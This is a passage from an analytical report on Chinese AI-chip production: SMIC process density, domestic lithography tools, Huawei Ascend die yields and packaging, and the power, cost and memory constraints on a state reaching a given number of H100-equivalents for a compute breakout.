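The gain would be modest. Epoch AI puts N+4 at about 137 million transistors per square millimetre, roughly 20% more than N+3, and expects it to reach Huawei's accelerators with the Ascend 970 in late 2028. That density is about 60% of N3P's, a TSMC process. For N+5, SMIC would probably have to move power wiring to the back of the chip, which means thinning the wafer and aligning new features with those on the other side. Even then, Ahmad and Wagner estimate a density of only 164 million transistors per square millimetre.

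SMIC may not be trying to print the smallest possible features. *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach* describes a patent application that combines the two techniques at looser pitches, apparently to give designers more flexibility, though at lower density.

### China's own lithography machines

SMIC has so far made its advanced chips mostly with imported lithography machines. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC developed its N+3 process with equipment bought before 2022 and some domestic tools. Without further imports, a long surge would eventually require Chinese replacements for the imported machines.

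A Chinese immersion DUV machine now exists. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reported in July that production had begun and that limited commercial use was the next step. In September, *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that SMIC and Huawei were still testing a machine from the Shanghai company Yuliangsheng. These reports don't necessarily conflict, because a factory has to test a new lithography machine for some time before using it on valuable wafers. Huawei is paying for much of the supply chain and persuading factories to try the tools.

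However, the machine isn't fully Chinese. Its projection lenses come from the German company Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If China can't make equivalent lenses, production depends on how many it can obtain. Even the target given in James (2026), *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, is only five DUV machines a year, compared with 130 at ASML. James describes Chinese toolmakers as much stronger in etching and deposition, which should help with multipatterning because spacers depend on those steps.

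EUV is much further away. James reports a Chinese EUV prototype that had made no chips by August 2026. In October, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex presented a 15-watt EUV light source, one component of such a machine, and the company says 90% of it is domestically made. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts the source three to five years from mass production, with power and long-term stability still to solve. Low power limits output because each wafer takes longer to expose.

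*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade. Two South Korean professors told Jo that China's announcements of progress may be meant to attract funding or to persuade Washington that its export restrictions are pointless. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho, said China had announced a DUV machine years ago, but he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. Epoch AI is less pessimistic but doesn't expect domestic machines to help SMIC print denser transistors before 2030. The SemiWiki forum contributor predicted an EUV version of N+4 as early as 2028, which looks very optimistic given that China's latest light source is a 15-watt prototype.

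### Larger packages

Huawei can use more silicon area per accelerator if SMIC can't fit many more transistors into each square millimetre. A lithography machine can print a die of at most about 850 mm², but a package can hold several dies side by side, connected through the interposer. Huawei plans to double the performance of its accelerators with each of the next two generations, for a fourfold gain between the Ascend 950 and the 970. N+4 adds only about 20% to density, so other changes must provide a more than threefold gain. Epoch AI expects most of that gain to come from larger dies and more dies per package.

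Putting more silicon in each package makes each accelerator more powerful, but it doesn't produce more transistors from a wafer. An accelerator with three times as much silicon uses about three times as much of SMIC's output. Larger packages therefore help a breakout reach a given total of H100e much less than Huawei's roadmap suggests. They do reduce the number of separate chips that have to exchange data during training, but a failed assembly can waste more dies and memory.

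Nvidia is making its packages larger too. TSMC plans to increase its maximum package size from 5.5 times the largest printable die in 2026 to 14 times in 2028.

### LogicFolding

Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Chipmakers already stack memory on logic, and some place supporting circuits underneath a computing die. LogicFolding instead splits a single block of logic between two dies, so one calculation may pass back and forth between them.

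For this to work, the dies need many short connections between them. The solder bumps that join the layers of HBM are too large and too far apart to provide enough. Huawei instead uses hybrid bonding, which places two dies face to face and joins tiny copper pads on one directly to those on the other. The pads are so close together that the bond works like an additional wiring layer. Signals that would otherwise cross the die on a long wire can take a short vertical path. A chip can run only as fast as its slowest path, so shortening the slowest paths allows higher speeds. It also saves power, because short wires mostly don't need the amplifying circuits that long ones do.

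Huawei's first folded chip is its 2026 Kirin phone processor, which has two layers over part of its area. According to Epoch AI, Huawei reported 54% higher density, a 13% higher peak clock speed and 41% lower power use. TrendForce reports that the power reduction is for the same performance on the same manufacturing process. *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* instead describes a 41% improvement in power efficiency, which would be a smaller gain, because a chip that uses 41% less power at the same performance does about 69% more work per watt. Either gain would be useful to a country that can't get better transistors.

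Huawei calculates density by counting the transistors in all the layers and dividing by the area of the package beneath them, so stacking raises the figure even though SMIC prints no smaller features. By this count, density rises from 155 million transistors per square millimetre in 2025 to 238 million in 2026, 292 million in 2030 and 400 million in 2031, which Huawei calls equivalent to a 1.4 nm process. Ahmad and Wagner convert the 2031 figure to 295 million on the scale where N+3 has 113 million. They add that Huawei's method would give about 460 million for an AMD accelerator due in 2026.

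Folding doesn't let SMIC make more transistors, because the second layer also has to come from a wafer. Any benefit in a breakout would come from each transistor running faster and using less power.

Huawei plans to fold chips into two stacked dies, first in several generations of phone chips and then, in 2030, in the Ascend 990 accelerator. Heat from a buried layer is hard to remove, and an accelerator draws hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone chip. A stack also fails if either die is bad, which is a much greater problem with large dies. China has some advantages, including a strong packaging industry and a memory maker, YMTC, that already uses hybrid bonding, and export controls don't cover most of the bonding equipment. But Nvidia expects to ship its Feynman accelerators in 2028, reportedly with stacked dies from TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process. A Chinese breakout before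 2030 would have to rely on unfolded chips from N+3 or N+4.

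## How many working accelerators come from one wafer?

When SMIC makes dies as large as an accelerator needs, most of those on a wafer may fail. The usual cause is a defect, such as a stray particle, a broken wire or a misplaced cut. If defects land at random and any one of them ruins a die, the share of dies that escape follows the Poisson formula:

yield = exp(−A × D)

A is the die's area in square centimetres, and D is the defect density, the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. Multiplying them gives the average number of fatal defects per die. When that average is one, about 37% of dies have none, because some of the others have two or more.

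SMIC doesn't publish its defect density. Epoch AI infers one from the Kirin 9020, a phone processor of 137 mm² made on the older N+2 process, by assuming that 70% of the dies work. That implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At the same density, a 400 mm² die yields 35% and an 800 mm² die only 12%. (Doubling the area squares the yield, and 0.35 squared is 0.12.)

The result depends heavily on the assumed 70% yield. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, published in March 2025, puts SMIC's yield on Huawei's phone processors between 50% and 70%. At 50%, the defect density would be 0.51 per cm² and a 400 mm² die would yield 13%. But the 665 mm² die of Huawei's earlier accelerators would then yield under 4%, far below any published figure for them, so the density of 0.26 per cm² implied by a 70% yield is probably closer.

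It may still be too low for the Ascend 950, which uses N+3. Tom's Hardware points out that transistors get gradually worse as the process drifts, but the yield of multipatterned wiring can collapse once misalignment exceeds what the design allows. A newer process with tighter wiring has less room for misalignment.

### From wafer to H100-equivalents

The standard estimate of how many dies fit on a round wafer is:

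dies per wafer ≈ πd² / 4A − πd / √(2A)

d is the wafer's diameter in millimetres and A is the die area in square millimetres. The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. A 300 mm wafer holds about 143 dies of 400 mm², or 80 dies of 665 mm². CSIS also gets roughly 80 for the larger die.

At a yield of 35%, about 50 of the 143 smaller dies work. Each Ascend 950 needs two, so there are enough for 25 packages. If 80% of the packages survive assembly, which is Epoch AI's assumption for the 910C, the wafer produces 20 accelerators. Each is equivalent to about half an H100, so the wafer provides about 10 H100e.

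The table repeats the calculation for the Ascend 910C and for a defect density of 0.14, a figure reported for SMIC in 2023. The 910C counts as 0.8 H100e.

| | 910C at 0.26 | 950 at 0.26 | 910C at 0.14 | 950 at 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of each logic die | 665 mm² | 400 mm² | 665 mm² | 400 mm² |
| Dies per wafer | 80 | 143 | 80 | 143 |
| Die yield | 18% | 35% | 39% | 57% |
| Good dies | 14 | 50 | 32 | 82 |
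| Pairs | 7 | 25 | 16 | 41 |
| Finished packages | 6 | 20 | 13 | 33 |
| H100e per wafer | 4.5 | 10 | 10 | 16.5 |

At the higher defect density, the smaller die more than doubles the computing power from a wafer. Very little of that gain comes from a better design, because the two accelerators have almost the same rated speed per square millimetre of logic. With no defects, a wafer of 950s would provide only about 13% more computing power than a wafer of 910Cs.

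The calculation supports Epoch AI's view that low yields led Huawei to shrink its dies. At a defect density of 0.07, about what TSMC achieves on comparable processes, 63% of 665 mm² dies would work. Large dies were therefore a reasonable choice when TSMC made them, but they became very wasteful once SMIC had to.

Splitting the logic into two dies also helps. If the 950's logic were on a single 800 mm² die, a wafer would hold about 65 dies and only eight would work, compared with 25 working pairs when the logic is split. With separate dies, a defect ruins only 400 mm² of silicon, and the factory can pair the working dies with each other. Using four 200 mm² dies would raise the yield to about 45 complete sets per wafer, but each die would need extra circuitry to communicate with the others, and the package would have more joints that could fail. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026)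 identifies smaller dies combined with advanced packaging as China's route to reasonable yields and large volumes.

It also conflicts with Huawei's plan to get more performance from larger dies and packages. If a future Ascend returned to 665 mm² dies before SMIC reduced its defects, each wafer would again produce less than half as much computing power.

### Clustered defects and partly working dies

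Real defects tend to cluster. One bad patch on a wafer may put five defects on a die that a single defect would have ruined, which leaves other dies clean. A common formula that allows for this is:

yield = (1 + A × D / α)^−α

A smaller α means stronger clustering. With α set to 3 and D adjusted so that the phone die still yields 70%, the yield is 39% at 400 mm² and 19% at 800 mm². The Poisson model gave 35% and 12%, so it may underestimate yields for large dies in particular.

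A die with a defect can also be useful. Accelerators contain many copies of the same computing core, so a manufacturer can switch off a damaged core and still sell the chip. Nvidia's A100 has 128 blocks of cores, but only 108 are active in the finished product. CSIS explains that Nvidia switches off damaged cores by blowing tiny electrical fuses on the chip, so a defect usually only slows the chip or disables a spare part.

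In the Poisson model at a defect density of 0.26, another 37% of 400 mm² dies have exactly one defect. If Huawei could salvage half of those, the usable share would rise from 35% to 54% and a wafer would yield up to 15 H100e instead of 10. CSIS reports that customers have shown little interest in degraded Huawei chips. A state attempting a breakout would probably be more willing to use them, although mixing fast and slow chips in one training run can leave the fast ones idle.

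Neither formula accounts for chips that have no defects but are too slow or too hot. *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023) distinguishes catastrophic yield, the share of chips without broken transistors, from parametric yield, the share that also pass tests of speed and power use. The manufacturer can relax the tests to keep more chips, but then the chips vary more. The article calls parametric yield the more important unknown at SMIC, so a low defect density isn't enough to determine how many usable accelerators a wafer produces.

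### Losses in packaging and stacking

Industry sources told CSIS that about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging, slightly below Epoch AI's assumption of 80%. Using 75% for the 950 reduces its output only slightly, from about 10 to 9.5 H100e per wafer.

Losing memory matters more, since each 910C contains eight stacks of HBM. At a packaging yield of 75%, making three working 910Cs uses 32 stacks instead of 24, and the state may be unable to replace the eight lost stacks.

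All of these figures are for a factory that tests dies before packaging them. If it paired untested dies at a 35% yield, only one package in eight would have two good dies. A wafer would then produce about seven working 950s instead of 20, and the factory would waste the memory in every failed package.

Some methods of stacking logic bring this problem back. Huawei's LogicFolding uses wafer-to-wafer bonding, which fuses two whole wafers before they are cut into dies, so a good die may be bonded to a bad one. Epoch AI calculates that, before counting bonding failures, about half of two-layer stacks would work if the dies were the size of the Kirin 9020, but only about 1% would if they were 800 mm².

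With 400 mm² dies, about 12% of two-layer stacks would work. Two bonded wafers would produce about 18 working stacks, while cutting up the same wafers and testing the dies first would produce 50 working pairs to place side by side. Each stack would have to perform almost three times as well as a side-by-side pair to get the same total performance from the two wafers. Adding a third layer would reduce the share of working stacks to about 4%.

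Die-to-wafer bonding avoids much of the compounding yield loss by placing dies that have already passed testing onto a second wafer. Sources disagree about whether China can buy the machines this requires. *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* quotes B.W. Yang, a professor at Taiwan's National Tsing Hua University, who says that strict US, Dutch and Japanese controls on these machines pushed Huawei towards wafer-to-wafer bonding. Epoch AI lists the same class of machine as uncontrolled. If Epoch AI is right, Huawei could use die-to-wafer bonding to avoid much of this loss when it stacks accelerator dies, which it plans to do in 2030.

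### What is SMIC's actual yield?

Neither SMIC nor Huawei publishes yields, so the public figures come from anonymous sources and analysts' estimates. The defect density of 0.14 comes from Patel and colleagues, who heard it from contacts in China in September 2023 and said TSMC's N5 and N6 had about half as many defects. They admitted that hearsay wasn't enough, so they added that SMIC's transistors and lower wiring looked clean in TechInsights' images and that Huawei's phones varied little in performance. But both observations concern a phone chip, and neither reveals the yield of a large die.

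Early reports on accelerator yields were much less favourable. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* examined a 2024 claim that four out of five Ascend 910Bs had defects. It was unclear whether those chips were useless or merely imperfect, and Tom's Hardware doubted that the total yield could be as low as 20% because production would then make no financial sense. That argument is weak because the Chinese government wants Huawei's chips at almost any price.

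In November 2024, Potkin's Reuters article *Huawei aims to mass-produce newest AI chip in early 2025* reported a yield of about 50% for the 910B and about 20% for the 910C. The 910C figure came from one source who had been briefed on the results. In February 2025, the Financial Times, citing two people, reported that the yield of Huawei's latest AI chips was close to 40%, twice the level of a year earlier (quoted in Wccftech). Tsai and Li's *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable* adds that Huawei was aiming for 60%.

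CSIS rejected the 40% figure the following month. Its industry sources insisted that the yield was still 20%, or about 16 fully functional dies out of 80. Analysts' estimates fell in between. Wccftech quotes an estimate of about 30% for 2025 from the bank Mizuho, and a post in the forum thread *Chinese semiconductor thread II* attributes a forecast of 30% through the end of 2025 to Morgan Stanley.

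The last column of the table gives the defect density that each yield would imply for a 665 mm² die under the Poisson model.

| Date | Source | Yield | What it counts | Implied defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Potkin | about 50% | Fully functional 910Bs | 0.10 |
| November 2024 | Potkin | about 20% | Fully functional 910Cs | 0.24 |
| February 2025 | Financial Times, quoted by Wccftech | close to 40% | "Functional" chips | 0.14 |
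| March 2025 | CSIS | about 20% | 910B dies with no defect that affects performance | 0.24 |
| 2025 | Mizuho, quoted by Wccftech | about 30% | Analysts' estimate for SMIC | 0.18 |

The dispute over whether yield is 20% or 40% is therefore nearly the same as a dispute over whether defect density is 0.26 or 0.14. The Financial Times figure matches the 2023 hearsay almost exactly, and CSIS's figure is close to the one implied by Epoch AI's assumption about phone chips. These matches lend the model some support, but they don't show which figure is right.

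The estimates may differ partly because they define a working chip differently. CSIS suggests that the Financial Times's sources included dies that worked at reduced performance. If 20% of the dies had no defects, another 32% would have exactly one. If about three-fifths of those were usable, the total would reach 40%, so both estimates could be correct for the same wafers.

Potkin's two figures are harder to reconcile, because a 910C contains two of the 910B's logic dies. If half the dies work and nobody tests them before assembly, a quarter of the pairs will be good, and a packaging yield of 80% would reduce that to 20%. This matches the reported figure, but the match may be a coincidence, because a factory in volume production would normally test its dies first. The sources may have seen results from different months or stages of production.

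TSMC's dies could also have distorted the figures. Huawei used them in both the 910B and the 910C, so a yield for finished accelerators may partly reflect TSMC's process.

Financial and delivery figures don't establish the yield either. Potkin gives 70% as the minimum yield for commercial viability, while Tsai and Li relay the claim that Huawei's line became profitable at 40%. The threshold depends on the price, which Huawei can set fairly high when its customers have few alternatives. Potkin also reports that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, ordered more than 100,000 910Bs in 2024 and had received fewer than 30,000 by July. Either poor yields or a lack of factory capacity would explain the shortfall.

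Wccftech has since relayed a more optimistic rumour of 60% to 70% yields on a SMIC "5 nm" process, which another tipster dismissed as invented. Even if the rumour were true, those yields on a 137 mm² phone die would imply a defect density of 0.26 to 0.37 per cm², which is no better than Epoch AI's assumption.

A yield of 20% in early 2025 seems more likely than 40%, mainly because CSIS specified what its figure counted and offered a plausible explanation for the 40% figure. No yield has been published in similar detail for the Ascend 950, but 10 H100e per wafer is a reasonable estimate for 2026, and 16.5 would be plausible after a year or two of improvement. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, expected SMIC's yields to improve as its 7 nm-class processes matured, and noted that even small gains raise output without using more of SMIC's capacity. Going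 from 10 to 16.5 H100e per wafer would raise output as much as processing 65% more wafers.

CSIS also expected yields to improve, because engineers learn from each batch and SMIC was acquiring inspection and measurement tools it had lacked. But it doubted that SMIC would match TSMC's best 7 nm yields, which relied on EUV. Even a defect density of 0.07 would bring the 950 to only about 22 H100e per wafer, so better yields could at most roughly double today's output.

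At 10 H100e per wafer, a million H100e would take 100,000 wafers. The 26,000 H100e for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 2,600 wafers. That is about four days of production at the 20,000 wafers a month that CSIS reported for SMIC's 7 nm line, though the state would also need enough memory for the accelerators.

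## How much speed, power and money does an older process cost?

A chip from an older process does less work per second, and it usually uses more electricity and costs more per unit of work. Rakesh Kumar, of the University of Illinois, argued in Fortune (2025) that advanced chips only make AI cheaper, so China can succeed without them. But *AI Chips* (2020), a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that older AI chips made AI at least ten times as expensive, mainly because of their electricity use, and that this put frontier AI virtually out of reach.

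### Real chips, from 28 nm to 4 nm

The table compares each chip with the H100 in the same number format. Speeds are for 16-bit arithmetic unless marked otherwise, and power is for the chip alone.

| Chip | Process | Peak speed (TFLOP/s) | Power (W) | Chips per H100e | kW per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v1 | 28 nm | 92 (8-bit integers) | 75 | 21.5 | 1.6 |
| Nvidia V100 | 12 nm | 125 | 300 | 7.9 | 2.4 |
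| Nvidia A100 | 7 nm | 312 | 400 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 7 nm-class | about 790 | – | 1.25 | – |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | SMIC N+3 | about 1,000 (8-bit) | – | 2 | – |
| Nvidia H100 | 4 nm | 989 | 700 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4 nm | 2,250 | 1,000 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The V100 figures come from a data sheet by NVIDIA (2019). The V100's die measures 815 mm² and holds 21.1 billion transistors, according to AIwire's *Nvidia’s Mammoth Volta GPU Aims High for AI, HPC* (2017). The H100's die is almost the same size, but the chip is about eight times as fast as the V100 and uses 70% less energy per operation.

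Google's first TPU, described in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017), doesn't fit the trend. It appears to need less power per H100e than the V100, despite its much older process. But Google built it only to run trained models, so it works in 8-bit integers, which need far simpler circuits. Training needs a wider range of numbers than 8-bit integers provide, so a state couldn't train a frontier model on copies of this chip.

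The Ascends' power use is less certain. Epoch AI estimates it only as hundreds of watts. If a 910C draws at most 1 kW, 910Cs need at most 1.25 kW per H100e, about the same as A100s. The calculations below therefore use the A100's 1.3 kW per H100e for Huawei's chips too, although the true figure may be somewhat lower.

### How much of the gain came from the process?

Nvidia also changed its designs at every step, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the process. *Defying Moore*, an article in a journal of the Association for Computing Machinery, gives scaling factors for moving the same circuit between nodes. The circuit uses 61% as much power at 7 nm as at 12 nm, and 43% as much at 5 nm. The H100's 4 nm process is a version of TSMC's 5 nm, so the process should have cut energy per operation by a factor of about 2.3 between the 12 nm V100 and the H100. The actual improvement was a factor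 of 3.4, which leaves a factor of about 1.5 for design.

Better design can make chips more efficient without a newer process. Nvidia's Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and its next generation, Blackwell (the B200 and B300), use the same 4 nm process, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), an analysis by the Washington think tank IFP. Yet the B200 needs 37% less power per H100e than the H100. Huawei has also gained from design. Its 910C is about 1.6 times as fast per square millimetre of logic as the A100, which *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, 2025) identifies as Nvidia's last 7 nm chip.

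The H100 also has an advantage in number formats, which has little to do with the process. The A100 has no 8-bit floating-point mode, so a developer who can train in 8-bit needs 6.3 A100s to replace one H100, instead of 3.2. However, a state can design that mode into a chip made on an older process, as Huawei did with the 950.

*Defying Moore* goes further and argues that the process matters much less than most people think. It divides a chip's running time into three shares: C, limited by computing speed; B, limited by memory bandwidth; and L, limited by delays such as waiting for an earlier result. If a new process speeds up these shares by factors of c, b and l, the overall gain is:

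speedup = 1 / (C/c + B/b + L/l)

Moving from 12 nm to 3 nm gives a c of 14.5, because 6.7 times as much computing circuitry fits in the same area and runs about 2.2 times as fast. The article sets b at 1, since a chip on an old process can use equally fast memory. For a language model with C at 64%, B at 26% and L at 10%, the move makes the chip only 2.9 times as fast. Moving from 7 nm to 3 nm makes it 1.45 times as fast.

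The gain depends almost entirely on the bandwidth share, which no process improvement can shrink. IFP notes that processing speed, not memory bandwidth, usually limits training. If C were 90% and B 10%, the same formula would give a gain of 6.2. A cut-off state may also be unable to get equally fast memory, and its older chips would then perform worse than the model implies.

*Defying Moore* also presents Galileo, a specialised 12 nm chip that would train slightly faster on average than a 350 W version of the H100, which would remove the power penalty entirely. But Galileo exists only in simulation, and it trained BERT, the only language model tested, more slowly than the H100. Its rated speed of 590 TFLOP/s is also almost five times what Nvidia achieved with the V100 on the same node and a similar area. Some of that gain is believable, because the V100 devotes silicon to 64-bit scientific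 arithmetic that AI doesn't need, but a state planning a breakout would take a large risk by relying on all of it. The article also calls software a significant hurdle for new architectures.

### Power at larger scales

The next table gives the number of chips and their power use for a 180-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which takes 16,000 H100e at the higher utilisation and 26,000 at the lower, and for a million H100e.

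| Compute | V100-class | A100-class | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 H100e | 127,000 chips, 38 MW | 51,000 chips, 20 MW | 16,000 chips, 11 MW |
| 26,000 H100e | 206,000 chips, 62 MW | 82,000 chips, 33 MW | 26,000 chips, 18 MW |
| 1 million H100e | 7.9 million chips, 2.4 GW | 3.2 million chips, 1.3 GW | 1 million chips, 0.7 GW |

A data centre also has to power its processors, networking and cooling. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that xAI's Colossus data centre needed about 300 MW for 200,000 chips. That is 1.5 kW per chip, roughly twice what an H100 draws by itself. With the same proportional overhead, a million H100e would take about 5 GW of V100-class chips, 2.7 GW of A100-class chips or 1.5 GW of H100s. V100-class chips would need 57 MW more than H100s for the smallest system in the table and 3.6 GW more for the largest.

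For older chips even this may be too low, because the overhead depends partly on the number of chips. As Epoch AI points out, connecting more of them takes more switches, ports and optical modules, which use power and floor space and fail more often. The chips fail too. If each one failed once every five years on average, a run on 16,000 H100s would lose a chip every 2.7 hours, while the same run on 127,000 V100s would lose one every 21 minutes. Unless the software can work around a missing chip, each failure stops the run and erases all work done since the last save.

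Operators can also save power by running chips more slowly. The 350 W version of the H100 in *Defying Moore* reaches 756 TFLOP/s, which is 76% of the full-power version's speed at half the power. A state with plenty of electricity but few chips would instead run every chip as hard as cooling allowed. Some of a Chinese cluster's inefficiency might therefore be deliberate.

### Wafer and chip prices

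A wafer from an older process is cheap, but it holds fewer transistors. *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000* reproduces the estimates from CSET's 2020 cost model:

| | 16/12 nm | 10 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per wafer | $3,984 | $5,992 | $9,346 | $16,988 |
| Price per chip | $331 | $274 | $233 | $238 |
| Implied chips per wafer | 12 | 22 | 40 | 71 |

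The last row, which divides the first by the second, shows that the model compares chips with equal numbers of transistors, not equal areas. A chip at 16/12 nm costs only 39% more than one at 5 nm, but it uses six times as much of a factory's wafer output. For a state with limited factory capacity, the extra wafers matter far more than the extra $93.

Jones (2020), in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices*, criticised CSET's model for assuming that every node has the same mix of costs and profit, and for using a depreciation rate that doesn't match TSMC's accounts. He concluded that its prices were too low for old nodes and too high for 5 nm, though not by a factor of ten. *Defying Moore* prices a 5 nm wafer at only 2.1 times a 12 nm one, compared with 4.3 times in CSET's model. At the lower ratio, a transistor costs almost twice as much at 12 nm as at 5 nm, so the older process looks worse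 than CSET suggested. But Jones also notes that a wafer costs less than half as much to make once the equipment has fully depreciated, which could benefit a state that owns an old factory.

SMIC's wafers probably cost more than TSMC's. A Korean press report reposted in SemiWiki's *China's largest foundry SMIC to start full-scale 5nm operation next year* (2025) quotes a securities analyst who expected SMIC's 5 nm prices to be 50% above TSMC's. Adding 50% to CSET's 5 nm price would put SMIC's at about $25,500 a wafer. At 20 finished Ascend 950s per wafer, the logic in each accelerator would cost about $1,300, and the logic for a million H100e would cost about $2.6 billion. A state could afford that even at today's yields and a wafer price several times higher.

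Accelerators sell for far more than the cost of their logic. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for the 950DT, the version of the Ascend 950 with faster memory, and about $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 delivers 0.34 TFLOP/s per dollar in 4-bit arithmetic, 3.4 times the 950DT's 0.10. IFP reports that frontier developers mostly use 8-bit arithmetic for training. The B300 runs at a third of its 4-bit speed in 8-bit arithmetic and the 950DT at half, so the gap falls to about 2.3 times. The two chips are about equal in memory bandwidth per dollar, which matters more for running models than for training them.

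At those prices, a million H100e would cost about $40 billion in 950DTs and $18 billion in B300s, while 26,000 H100e would cost about $1 billion and $460 million. IFP found a smaller difference for Huawei's previous chip, the 910C, with the H200 offering only about 16% more processing per dollar. But the real difference was probably larger, because McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that the 910C performed about 60% as well as an H100 in practice, compared with 80% on paper.

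These penalties look much less severe than CSET's factor of ten, partly because buyers now pay so much for the chip that electricity is a minor expense. Epoch AI puts the 2025 price of an H100 at $26,000. Running one for four years at 1.5 kW takes about 53,000 kWh, which would cost $4,200 at an assumed 8 cents per kWh. Getting the same computing power from V100-class chips would take about $14,300 of electricity, over three times as much, but the extra $10,000 is well below the price of an H100.

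Demand for computing power has also outgrown supply, so companies that can't get enough new chips will pay well for old ones. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, reported in May that H100 rental prices had risen, although they normally fall as better chips arrive.

The prices include large profits. According to Epoch AI, Google's TPU v6e gives 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, while Nvidia's GB300 gives 2.3 times as much. Epoch AI bases the TPU figure on what Google pays its suppliers and the Nvidia figure on what customers pay Nvidia. A state that designs and builds its own accelerators would be in Google's position, so Huawei's selling price probably overstates what the chips would cost China in a breakout.

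### China's electricity

China's national electricity supply is large enough to meet the extra demand. McGuire says China equals or surpasses the United States in electricity generation and every other input to AI except computing power. Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* cites projections that Chinese data centres will use 400 to 600 TWh a year by 2030. Running a million H100e of A100-class chips all year would take about 24 TWh, or 4% to 6% of that. The same computing power from V100-class chips would take about 45 TWh. Connecting several gigawatts to particular sites could still be slow.

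Local governments in China already pay part of the extra power cost. Trivium China's *China subsidizes power for AI data centers* (2025) relays a Financial Times report that subsidies were cutting some large data centres' energy bills by up to half, after technology companies complained about the cost of running less efficient domestic chips. Semafor's *China slashes big data centers’ electric bills* (2025) lists Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent among the companies facing higher bills after Beijing banned certain Nvidia chips in September 2025.

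According to Wccftech's *China Is Actually Subsidizing Electricity*, the Financial Times reported that Chinese chips are 30% to 50% less power-efficient than Nvidia's H20, which Nvidia slowed down to meet US export rules. A chip that is 50% less efficient uses twice as much electricity for the same work, so halving the price of electricity would offset the extra use even at the top of that range.

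The comparison with the H20 can't apply to training, though. The H20 draws about 400 W for only 0.15 H100e, so a 910C that was 30% to 50% less efficient would draw 3 to 4 kW. The report probably compared the chips when running finished models, where the H20 benefits from its fast memory.

Trivium China concludes that cheap power frees Huawei from engineering limits that Nvidia faces. This helps explain systems such as Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which joins 384 accelerators to make up for each one being weaker. Trivium China also expects China's data-centre construction to accelerate sharply once its chip supply improves, which implies that chips are scarcer than power.

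### Can a state simply ignore the cost?

Kumar is right about a single run just over a low treaty limit, because any state with an AI programme could pay for one on older chips. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 260 H100-equivalents at 25% utilisation, or about 2,100 V100-class chips drawing 0.6 MW.

A state indifferent to cost could also complete one frontier-sized training run, at least with 7 nm-class chips. The 26,000 H100e needed for 10²⁶ FLOP would take 52,000 Ascend 950s, which would cost about $1 billion at Huawei's assumed price and draw roughly 70 MW including overhead. With V100-class chips, the state would need 206,000 accelerators, slightly more than Colossus has, and about 130 MW. Their electricity for the 180 days would cost only about $46 million at 8 cents per kWh, but keeping that many chips working together would be much harder than paying for them. In a secret breakout, a larger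 power supply would also be easier for inspectors to notice.

The argument fails for a state that wants to keep pace with its rivals. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to produce 23 million H100e in 2026. Matching that with Ascend 950s would take about 62 GW of power. Epoch AI puts the capacity of all the world's AI data centres in late 2025 at tens of gigawatts. At 10 H100e per wafer, it would also take 2.3 million wafers, almost ten times what SMIC's 7 nm line makes in a year by CSIS's count. McGuire calculates that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it making less than half as much as Nvidia. More money can't close that gap quickly, because export controls restrict the equipment for new factories.

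Rivals' chips also keep improving. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds that performance per watt has improved by a factor of 1.34 a year, almost entirely through better chips. At that rate, a state that stayed on the same chips for four years would need about 3.2 times as much electricity as its rivals for the same computing power.

A state short of 7 nm-class capacity might also use its 14 nm lines. A wafer holds about 63 dies the size of a V100's, which would together provide 8 H100e if every die worked. That is close to the 10 H100e that SMIC probably gets from a wafer of Ascend 950s at current yields. But a million H100e would take 7.9 million of these accelerators. With 16 GB each, the V100's minimum, they would need about 60% more high-bandwidth memory in total than a million H100s with 80 GB each.

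## Where would the memory come from?

A cut-off state can hardly spare extra high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for 14 nm chips, because HBM already limits how many Ascend chips Huawei can finish. Patel and colleagues noted in 2025 that Beijing had asked Washington in trade talks to relax the controls on HBM, but not to restore access to TSMC or lithography tools, which also suggests that memory is in short supply. How much the shortage would hurt a breakout depends on what the chips are for, since some AI work needs fast memory far more than other work.

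### How HBM works

An HBM stack is made of DRAM dies, the same basic kind of memory a laptop uses. The manufacturer grinds each die down to tens of microns, etches vertical holes through it and fills them with copper so that signals can pass from die to die.

HBM is fast mainly because the interposer connects it to the logic die with so many wires. An HBM3 stack has 1,024 data wires, each carrying up to 6.4 billion bits a second, which adds up to 819 gigabytes a second. Memory wires on an ordinary circuit board can be just as fast, but the board doesn't have room for nearly as many. The Ascend 950DT's four stacks move a total of 4 terabytes a second, or about 1 terabyte per stack.

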